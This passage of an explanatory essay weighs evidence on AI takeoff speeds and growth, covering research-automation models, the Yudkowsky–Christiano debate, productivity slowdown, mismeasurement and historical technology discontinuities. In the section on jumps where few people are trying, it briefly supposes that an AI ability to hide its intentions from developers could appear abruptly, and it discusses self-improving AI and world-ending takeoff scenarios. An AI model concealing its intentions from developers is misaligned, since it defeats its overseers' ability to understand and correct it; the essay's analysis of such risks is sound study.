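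The most direct objection is that AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Researchers learn much of what they know by training models and observing the results, so a million extra researchers would help little if they were all waiting for the same chips. The equation can include this limit. If AI labour and computing power each contribute half of research effort, and computing power is fixed, R rises only with the square root of A, and p becomes λ/2 + φ. For λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, that lowers p from 1.5 to 1, so the growth rate no longer rises. If experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all, the limit is tighter.

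Better software can loosen this constraint, because more efficient training lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. They could also choose their experiments better. Tamay Besiroglu, associate director of the research group Epoch, makes a similar argument about research in general in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 exchange with Clancy. If 1,000 times more mental effort went into research, he thinks researchers would run many tests in parallel, design them to yield more information and replace some with simulations. This argument is weaker for AI methods that have to be tested in the largest training runs, because those runs can take up a large part of a company's computing power however well it designs them.

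### Harder ideas and unfinished automation

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, doubts that partial automation of research would speed up growth much. He and Besiroglu each estimated the chance that AI able to do most or all human work would raise growth to at least ten times its past rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy uses a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing new technology requires many tasks, and researchers can't skip any of them. If machines take over half the tasks and the people who did them stand idle, research goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and research takes half the time. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks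 each year while each task becomes 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent. Automation could therefore continue for a century without speeding up growth, which roughly matches the American record.

In the same model, growth can also rise without full automation. If machines take over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and research gets harder in proportion to progress at the same ratio as before, growth climbs towards 21 percent a year. It takes about two decades to reach half that rate, by which time machines do roughly 90 percent of the tasks. The pace of automation therefore matters as much as whether a few human tasks remain at the end.

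Besiroglu expects that pace to increase. Past automation usually handled one small part of production at a time and needed an engineer to design each machine, while a general AI system could take on many tasks at once. Firms can also buy computing power far faster than a country can raise and train researchers. He thinks that even if AI could do only 75 percent of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human inputs. Davidson used to worry that the last 10 percent of tasks would hold back the economy, but he now thinks AI that could do 90 percent would speed up AI research enough for AI to do the rest fairly soon.

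Clancy replied that the incentive to automate the remaining tasks has always existed and has grown with wages. He added that rich countries spend far more on research than they used to, yet growth hasn't picked up. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", from clinical trials and building permits to the time crops take to grow. Besiroglu has answers to many of these individually, but Clancy argues that they add up. His argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, where most of the work happens on computers and there is little regulation.

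Diminishing returns are a separate problem, and automation doesn't remove them. Alexander mentions research suggesting that science has needed exponentially more researchers to keep up a constant rate of discovery. If technology grew more slowly than the number of researchers, λ/(1 − φ) was below 1, and AI on a fixed stock of chips would produce a burst of progress that faded. Better evidence from AI itself could shift the estimate either way, because algorithms have improved much faster than technology in general, but the money and computing power behind them have also grown much faster.

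### Why "slow takeoff" is a misleading name

Several supporters of gradual change dislike the label "slow takeoff" because continuous change can still be fast. Alexander begins *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski safely. Another post makes the same point in its title, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Davidson's report also assigns some probability to a takeoff that is continuous but fast by Christiano's definition.

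The name "slow takeoff" can also mislead readers about dates. Christiano's slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, because useful AI arrives before the most powerful AI. For a given difficulty of building AI that can do every cognitive task, a slower takeoff also means that such AI arrives sooner, because weaker systems start helping with the research earlier. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays its end by three years. Yudkowsky objects to holding difficulty constant, because people who expect a slow takeoff often also think that powerful AI is harder to build, and so expect it later.

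Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test would leave institutions little time to adapt. World output would double within four years, and on the smooth curve with p = 1.5 it would be doubling every year less than a decade later.

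## The view that progress comes in jumps

Historians of technology and scholars of industry have long described progress as occasional breakthroughs separated by stretches of gradual improvement, though most of them weren't thinking about AI. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano, that a near-complete precursor can have little of a technology's eventual impact, resembles this view but is a stronger claim.

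### Breakthroughs and what follows them

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides inventions into two kinds. Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". In a macroinvention, "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" appears more or less out of nothing (Mokyr's original definitions, quoted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*).

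Mokyr thinks microinventions and macroinventions have different causes. Microinventions respond to prices and institutions, and they account for much of the steady rise in productivity. Macroinventions usually come from lucky breakthroughs, so economic incentives affect them only weakly. Nuvolari likens a macroinvention to the start of a new "technological paradigm", a framework engineers share for choosing problems and looking for solutions. If this is right, forecasters can extrapolate improvement within a paradigm but can't tell when the next one will arrive.

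A new idea doesn't always bring a jump in performance. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a radical invention, but it wasted nearly all the energy in its coal, and for decades people used it mainly to pump water out of mines. Mokyr's distinction is therefore better evidence that progress is hard to predict than that it is discontinuous in AI Impacts' sense.

In their 1990 paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman looked for breakthroughs in performance in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over several decades. In the cycle they describe, a breakthrough begins an "era of ferment", in which versions of the new technology compete with one another and with the old technology. The competition ends when most of the industry settles on a dominant design. Firms then improve that design in small steps until another breakthrough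 restarts the cycle.

Anderson and Tushman found that most of the technical progress in these industries came during the eras of ferment. The first version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design, and sales peaked only after a dominant design had emerged. Technical progress therefore came in bursts, and its commercial effects followed later. Three industries are a small sample, but the pattern fits the history of electric light fairly well.

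Daniel Levinthal explained in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) how a modest technical step can look revolutionary. He compared a technology entering a new market to a population moving into a new habitat, where it can form a new species. Heinrich Hertz built wireless equipment to study electromagnetic waves in a laboratory. Others adapted it for telegraphy, then for voice, and finally for broadcasting. Each move required fairly little new technology, but the new market had different needs and often much more money, so development sped up. Levinthal's account gives Yudkowsky some support, because a technology's impact can jump when the technology itself has barely changed.

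### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden AI takeoff long before he debated Christiano. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out his argument more formally, starting from I. J. Good's idea of machines that build ever smarter machines. Whether this process takes off depends on returns to investment, or how much ability is gained from a bigger brain, more computing power or a better design. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve, so that historical evidence could count against it.

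Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection favours one only if the benefits outweigh these disadvantages. Because the brains of human ancestors kept growing, he infers that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "wiring algorithms" were improving. He doesn't think size alone explains human intelligence. He pointed out in 2021 that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that extra brain tissue would use a smaller share of a large animal's energy.

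He concludes that a fairly small change in design can produce a very large change in ability. Evolution shaped human ancestors to make stone tools and outwit one another, and their descendants used much the same brains to build spacecraft. If AI developers found a comparable design, they could also make it 100 times larger by adding computer chips, whereas the size of the skull limited how much evolution could enlarge the brain.

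Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so engineering ability could change quickly as a side effect, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly. He also thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly size, along with changes already under way in other primates.

The human case shows that such a step is possible, but not that AI developers will come across one before they have built and sold many weaker systems. Yudkowsky allowed that current training methods, which absorb huge numbers of shallow patterns, might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

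### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that a small change can have a huge effect when it takes a process past the point where it sustains itself. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it.

The same arithmetic applies to AI that improves AI. Let m be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. When m is below 1, a single improvement eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − m), counting itself. The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Raising m by 2 percent, from 0.99 to 1.01, removes the limit in the formula, and the total passes two million after 1,000 rounds.

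How sudden this would be depends on how quickly m rises. The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 measured its neutrons as they added each layer, so they could predict when it would become self-sustaining. AI researchers might get a similar warning, because the feedback would multiply their progress by two, then five, then ten before becoming self-sustaining. They would get no warning if a single new method raised m from 0.5 to 1.1. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to become self-sustaining, which implies an m of about 0.1 to 0.2. At that level, feedback adds no more than a quarter to each improvement.

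Christiano framed the same process as a question of how long an AI would need to improve itself explosively without human help. He guessed that this time would halve roughly every year. On that trend, an AI that needed two years would appear 13 years before one that needed two hours, so the slower system would have transformed the world first. Yudkowsky doubted that any such trend existed. He expected the time to fall from "never" to quite a short time once AI had the right kind of general ability.

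In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the classic arguments for a sudden jump. He called the scenario behind them "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI has only modest effects until one project produces a system with broad human-level ability, which soon becomes far more capable. He thought its supporters had argued for it in surprisingly little detail, although much of their case for catastrophe depended on it. If abilities arrive gradually, people can find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

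Garfinkel also pointed out that improving AI involves many kinds of work, which AI will probably take over at different times, so there is no obvious moment at which self-improvement would begin. This is a good reason to expect m to rise gradually. But m can rise gradually and still pass 1, and Garfinkel didn't claim to have ruled out a jump.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

In their 2021 debate, each man expected some measures to stay smooth, but they chose different ones.

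| Measure | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Speeds up visibly before the most powerful AI arrives | Stays near its trend until AI can bypass the human economy |
| AI's usefulness at a given task | Rises fairly smoothly | Can jump when someone finds a key idea |
| Investment in AI and income from it | Grow very large beforehand | May stay limited, and needn't include the decisive system |
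| AI's contribution to AI research | Builds up over years | May go from minor to self-sustaining in anything from hours to a couple of years |

Like Karpathy, Yudkowsky expected separate advances to average out in world output. He also thought regulation would block most of the gains from early AI. For instance, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little if approval still took years. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips had more room to grow, and that some country would probably build them.

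Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet because both would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concerned the last months before AI destroyed the world, when winning a bet would be worth little. His forecasts for ordinary products were also very broad. Christiano expected annual income from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, to start below $10 million and roughly double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two.

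Christiano objected that anyone who makes such broad forecasts can't later claim that events proved them right. Yudkowsky answered that people find smooth curves in hindsight, after learning which measure to plot. Both points are reasonable. A broad forecast may honestly describe an unpredictable world, but a surprising event is little evidence that it was right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. If AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, they should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times (92/84) as much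 as Yudkowsky.

AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that Christiano confirmed the result. He had written that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he had warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. AI had also reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so the gold was not a sudden leap from low performance.

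### Jumps where few people are trying

Christiano's warning is part of a general reply to examples of sudden progress. When many people compete to improve something, they soon find the easy gains, and each new idea adds little. But one serious project can make many easy gains at once if hardly anyone has tried before. Christiano applied this explanation to AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Individuals or small groups had written the earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had a large team and far more computing power. He still estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the old trend.

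How much a project improves a technology could depend heavily on how neglected the field is. Suppose a technology doubles in performance whenever total research spending on it doubles. If people have spent $1 million so far, a new $100 million project raises performance about 100-fold. If they have already spent $100 billion, the same project raises it by 0.1 percent, and a 100-fold gain would take about $10 trillion.

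One group suddenly outspending everyone else is unlikely to make AI progress jump. In 2021 the largest AI projects cost perhaps $100 million, so a secret trillion-dollar project would have had 10,000 times as much money. If the computing power used in the largest projects was growing tenfold a year, the secret project would have been about four years ahead, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on data centres, so there is much less room to outspend them.

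Heavy spending does less to prevent a jump that comes from a new idea. Yudkowsky argued that breakthroughs often occur at the edge of a large field, where there is little investment. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were spending money on transport, but few were trying to build aeroplanes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry that AI researchers crowd into popular approaches. Hundreds of billions of dollars spent on one kind of AI may leave a better kind almost unexplored.

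A neglected method would still have to beat systems that thousands of people had spent years improving. Early versions of new technologies often perform badly, as Newcomen's engine did, and today's AI companies have the money to adopt a promising rival method quickly. Even a radical idea might therefore go through a few years of visible improvement before it changed the world. Christiano's argument seems convincing about jumps in spending, but only moderately convincing about jumps in ideas. It also applies only to abilities that companies are trying to improve, so an ability that nobody measures or sells, such as hiding intentions from developers, could still appear abruptly.

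### What would distinguish a world of jumps

People who expect jumps can accept many of the same near-term trends as people who expect smooth acceleration, but the two groups disagree about how much they can infer from those trends about the future. In Yudkowsky's view, growth could remain ordinary until AI can act without human institutions, and the world economy might never double in four years before then. Ordinary growth isn't good evidence for his view, though, because Karpathy predicts it too.

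A clearer sign of a jump would be a very valuable system with no moderately valuable predecessor. Christiano said he would be astonished if somebody spent $1 billion on a technology and it then began to earn $100 billion a year. If progress comes in jumps, this could happen, and the project could gain a lead that its competitors had no time to close.

Evidence could also favour Christiano before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said that 10 percent growth in world output within a year would look like the start of what Christiano forecast, if AI had clearly caused it and the economy wasn't just recovering from a slump. Under his own model, he also considered it nearly impossible for AI to attract trillions of dollars of investment and earn trillions before the decisive system appeared. Spending on AI has grown some way towards that level since 2021, but income on that scale would be much stronger evidence.

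Yudkowsky said one possible early sign in favour of his view would be language models no longer improving with size and needing a new kind of architecture to go much further. He would take this as evidence that human brains also differ from other apes' brains in kind, not just in scale.

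## The view that progress has slowed, and the dispute over measurement

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the greatest leap in living standards is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed ordinary life more than anything since. A typical American household in 1870 carried in its water, burned wood or coal for heat and lit its rooms with candles or oil. By 1970 most homes had electricity, running water, an indoor toilet, a telephone, a television and a car.

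Many of these changes could happen only once. A house with running water can't gain it again, and passenger jets fly no faster today than around 1960. Gordon accepts that computers and the internet transformed entertainment, communication and information, but he thinks they did much less for food, clothing, housing, transport and work in the home. His US growth rates follow the same pattern.

| Period | Labour productivity | Output per person |
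|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.79% a year | 1.84% a year |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% a year | 2.41% a year |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% a year | 1.77% a year |

These figures help explain why Karpathy sees a constant growth rate where Gordon sees a slowdown. Growth in labour productivity fell by 1.2 percentage points after 1970, but growth in output per person fell by only about half as much, because hours worked per person had been falling before 1970 and rose slightly afterwards. Hours rose largely because more women took paid jobs, which was also a change that could happen only once.

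Gordon's figures also show that productivity grew almost as slowly before 1920 as after 1970, so the fifty years in between look like the exception. He attributes the slow growth before 1920 to the decades that electricity and the combustion engine took to spread.

The contrast is sharper for TFP. Gordon estimates that it grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 percent a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, as firms adopted the internet and cheap computers, then fell to 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. Gordon considers the recovery temporary and expects no lasting return to mid-century rates.

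The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), but put less weight on particular inventions. He thinks Americans grew rich from "low-hanging fruit", which included free land, major technological breakthroughs and clever children who had never had much schooling. Only about 6 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1900, compared with roughly three quarters by the late 1960s, and no later reform could repeat a gain of that size. Cowen expected new breakthroughs eventually, so he saw the slowdown as a pause, though possibly a long one.

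### How steady growth can hide falling research productivity

If the easy discoveries have gone, each new one should take more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing growth with the research effort behind it. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that each researcher produces. Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, and 13 years later it takes 200 researchers to achieve the same 2 percent. Research productivity has halved, but anyone who looked only at the technology would see steady progress.

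In the 2017 working version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. A less able researcher presumably earns less and so counts as less than one researcher. Hiring weaker researchers therefore doesn't by itself make research productivity appear to fall.

| Area | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for research productivity to halve |
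|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 percent a year throughout the period, doubling about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The figure depends on which companies' spending is included, and other ways of adding up the industry's research give a fall in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

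For medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared the number of published clinical trials with the years of life saved by falling death rates. Each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. By one of their measures, research productivity for cotton rose over the whole period.

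Research productivity for the whole economy is a good check on whether new technologies make up for diminishing returns in old ones, because total growth includes the contribution of new technologies. It still fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than two. The result is therefore mainly evidence that growth takes more research than it used to, whereas Gordon claims that growth has slowed.

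If research effort stopped rising, falling research productivity would slow TFP growth. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1 percent rise in TFP lowers research productivity by about 3.4 percent. At that rate, with a fixed number of researchers, TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year would fall to 0.75 percent in about 20 years. They suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the recent global productivity slowdown.

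Their estimates also bear on whether AI could set off runaway progress. With λ = 1 in the research equation, the figure of 3.4 is the value of 1 − φ, so the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is about 0.3 for the whole economy. That is far below the 1 needed for better technology to accelerate research without extra investment in machines. For chips, each 1 percent improvement lowered research productivity by only 0.2 percent, so the ratio is about 5. The paper can therefore support both Clancy's doubts about the economy and Davidson's expectations for computing. However, the ratio for chips is probably too high, because chip designers also benefited from research in other fields.

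Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, research productivity has fallen sharply if measured by percentage growth but risen sharply if measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors about 3 million times, and the number added each year rises by the same factor. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 160,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971.

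Percentages are still the right way to judge whether growth of 2 percent a year can continue, but less clearly the right way to judge whether scientists are running out of ideas.

### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by a constant amount each year. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That increase amounted to growth of 2.45 percent at first, 1.3 percent by 1983 and 0.9 percent by 2019. This is linear growth, the case p = 0 in the equation dA/dt = k·A^p.

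If Philippon is right, the United States had no slowdown after 1970 that needs explaining. TFP kept rising by its usual amount each year, and economists saw a slowdown because they had expected a constant percentage increase. By the same measure, the euro area and Japan did slow down. Their yearly gains fell by more than half after 1990, which is more than he would expect from countries that had finished catching up.

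Philippon tested the idea by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983. Both fitted those years equally well, but the straight line gave a much better forecast for 1984 to 2019. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries with data going back to 1890, updating the trend each year. The exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger on average, and the linear model was more accurate in every country.

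A single linear trend can't describe all of history, because extending the American trend of 1890 backwards gives a TFP of zero in 1831. Philippon therefore lets the yearly increase in TFP change when a new general-purpose technology arrives. He finds such changes in Britain around 1650 and 1830, and in the United States around 1930, when the yearly increase more than tripled as firms made full use of electricity and the combustion engine. He puts the chance of another change at 0.5 to 1 percent a year. On this account, progress is linear for a century or more at a time, with rare accelerations, and AI could cause the next one.

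The underlying disagreement is about how much one invention helps the next. Philippon imagines the American productivity boom of the 1930s coming 20 years earlier. In an exponential model, every later gain would have multiplied that head start, so TFP would now be 58 percent higher, compared with 10 percent higher in his model. He thinks a microscope that leads to better medicines isn't enough to produce exponential growth, because the medicines would also have to lead to better microscopes. He finds it hard to imagine such a loop in services "short of a true AI revolution".

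*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Philippon for not calculating in his tests how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. Without that ratio, readers can't easily weigh his evidence against what they already believed.

A rough calculation suggests that his American forecast test is good evidence but not decisive. Extending the average growth rate of 1947 to 1983 would put TFP at about 3.5 in 2019, compared with 2.8 on the straight line. But annual TFP growth after the war had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the yearly variations are independent and their effects last, a forecaster who estimates the trend from 36 years of data and extends it for another 36 should expect a typical error of about 13 percent. The difference between the two forecasts is a little under twice that. The other countries add less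 evidence than that many cases normally would, since many were catching up with the United States after the war and would have slowed anyway.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) answered much of this criticism with a test that does use likelihoods. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being right, and allowed the trend in both models to change over time. The data were inconclusive until about the 1970s, then increasingly favoured the additive model, whose probability was close to 100 percent by 2022. The result held when the size of yearly shocks could also change. This matters because percentage growth was much more erratic before the Second World War, which could have made the exponential model look bad for reasons unrelated to the trend.

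Callum Jones and colleagues concede that they can't rule out models in which growth accelerates slightly in absolute terms. Their test was also inconclusive for China. The evidence against constant percentage growth in American TFP since the war is now fairly strong, but the evidence that TFP grows by exactly constant amounts is weaker. A forecaster who accepts that the amounts are at least roughly constant should expect percentage growth to keep falling until something changes the size of the yearly gains.

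### How a price index can miss progress

All of these findings rely on official estimates of output, which understate progress whenever a price index misses an improvement in quality.

Suppose an oil lamp costs $1 a week to run and gives 100 units of light. Then an electric lamp appears that costs $2 a week and gives 1,000 units. A traditional price index treats the electric lamp as a new product and tracks its price only from then on. If its running cost later rises to $2.20, the index shows that lighting has become 10 percent more expensive. But the price of a unit of light has fallen from 1 cent to 0.22 cents, a drop of 78 percent.

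Nordhaus found the same error in the real history of lighting. He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours, which an old 100-watt bulb gives in under 40 minutes, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and 0.12 cents in 1992. The true price of light therefore fell more than 300-fold, while a traditional index would have shown it rising three- to fivefold. The gap between the two is the roughly thousandfold error mentioned earlier, or 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year. An average worker needed more than five hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

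In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee and led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and better quality, 0.4 to ignoring how shoppers switch to cheaper alternatives when prices change, and 0.1 to ignoring their move to discount stores. An error of 1.1 points a year adds up to more than 30 percent over 25 years.

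Gordon, who served on the Boskin Commission, doesn't think official statistics are accurate, but he thinks they understated progress even more before 1970, when households gained electric light, cars and effective medicines. Life expectancy, which doesn't depend on a price index, fits his account. Bloom and colleagues report that American life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950.

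### The value of free digital goods

Many digital services pose a different problem because they are free. GDP includes advertising spending only indirectly, through the prices of the advertised products, and it includes almost nothing for the benefit people get from a free search or map.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure that benefit in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a certain amount of money. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps. In some of the experiments, the researchers paid a few randomly selected participants to give up Facebook, so everyone in those experiments had a reason to answer honestly.

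These sums can't be added directly to GDP, which values products at their market price, not the most people would pay. Clean tap water would have a very high value if measured by the most people would pay, yet it adds little to GDP. Search engines and email were also in wide use before productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, so part of their value belongs to the earlier years of fast growth.

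Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2004. That is a lot for one website, but even at the upper estimate, it would take about 14 such services to add 1.5 points a year, which is roughly how much labour productivity growth fell.

### Why missing output doesn't explain the slowdown

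Nordhaus, the Boskin Commission and the studies of digital goods all give good reasons to think that people live better than official figures suggest. It doesn't follow that the slowdown is an illusion. For that to be true, the statistics would have to miss more growth now than they did before:

true slowdown = measured slowdown − (growth missed after − growth missed before)

If the statistics missed 1.1 points of productivity growth every year, both before and after 1970, Gordon's figures for labour productivity growth would rise from 2.82 to 3.92 percent for 1920 to 1970, and from 1.62 to 2.72 percent for 1970 to 2014. Living standards would be much higher than the official figures show, but the slowdown would still be 1.2 points. The error in the consumer price index may even have shrunk since the Boskin report. Brent Moulton, a former official at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimated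 it at 0.85 points in 2018.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, examined the later slowdown in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015. Without the slowdown, he calculated, output in 2015 would have been at least $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per American. The largest published estimate of the benefits of the internet and related technologies covered only about a third of that amount.

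The industries that make digital products are also too small for so much of their output to have gone unmeasured. If they made up 8 percent of an $18 trillion economy, their official output was about $1.4 trillion. To account for the missing $3 trillion, their true output would have to be roughly three times the official figure.

Syverson also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much they used or produced digital technology. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the heaviest users should have slowed the most. He also compared total American income with measured output, since companies' payments to people who create free products count as income even if the products go uncounted. Income had exceeded output, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

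David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). By their measure, labour productivity growth fell by about 1¾ percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2004–2014. They corrected the official prices of computers and other equipment, which did not fully reflect improvements in quality, and this made the measured slowdown slightly larger. Official prices for some equipment had become less accurate over time, but the United States made much more of this equipment in the earlier period, so the errors hid more output then.

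Smartphones and free websites also raise the question of what productivity should measure. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argue that much of the benefit of these technologies comes from helping people make better use of their free time. Someone who watches free videos all evening may be better off even though no firm has become more productive. A full measure of living standards should include that benefit, but they estimated that such gains were too small to offset the slower growth of everything people buy.

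## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Productivity figures combine thousands of technologies, so they can rise smoothly even if many of those technologies improve in jumps. To find out how common jumps are, researchers have to look at technologies one at a time. AI Impacts did this in its investigation of discontinuities, measuring each jump by how many years ahead of trend it came.

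### The search for jumps

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then looked for measures with usable data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

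They assumed that past progress had been linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and reconsidered the trend at each new data point. If progress seemed to have entered a faster phase, they started a new trend at the third fast point. Counting only robust jumps, those that clearly broke an established trend, excluded many apparent jumps in short or noisy records.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Jumps found |
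|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 | 88 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 16 | 20 |
| A century or more | 15 | 39 |
| A century or more, robust | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 robust jumps of a century or more, because one event can affect several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. The ten events aren't independent pieces of evidence, because four of them concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic.

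On average, robust jumps of a century or more accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress, or 38 percent in trends with at least one such jump. AI Impacts treats its rates as rough upper bounds for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But they may have missed some jumps, because they studied certain trends only for short periods.

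Nuño Sempere tried to get a more representative sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the list. He assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8 percent, compared with AI Impacts' own figure of 32 percent.

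Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse because he relied on quick judgement instead of data. He also thought AI Impacts' test was too strict. For example, it excludes the fall in book prices after the printing press because the earlier price record is too unclear. The true share of technologies with a jump of this size could therefore be higher than 8 percent, but 32 percent is probably too high.

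### Three jumps and their causes

The size of a jump can depend heavily on what researchers measure and which trend they compare it with, as AI Impacts' results for three well-known cases show.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per dollar | No clear advance |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 years |
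| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Record speed of aircraft | None of ten years or more |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Tonnage, exponential trend | 416 years |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Tonnage, hyperbolic trend | 11 years |

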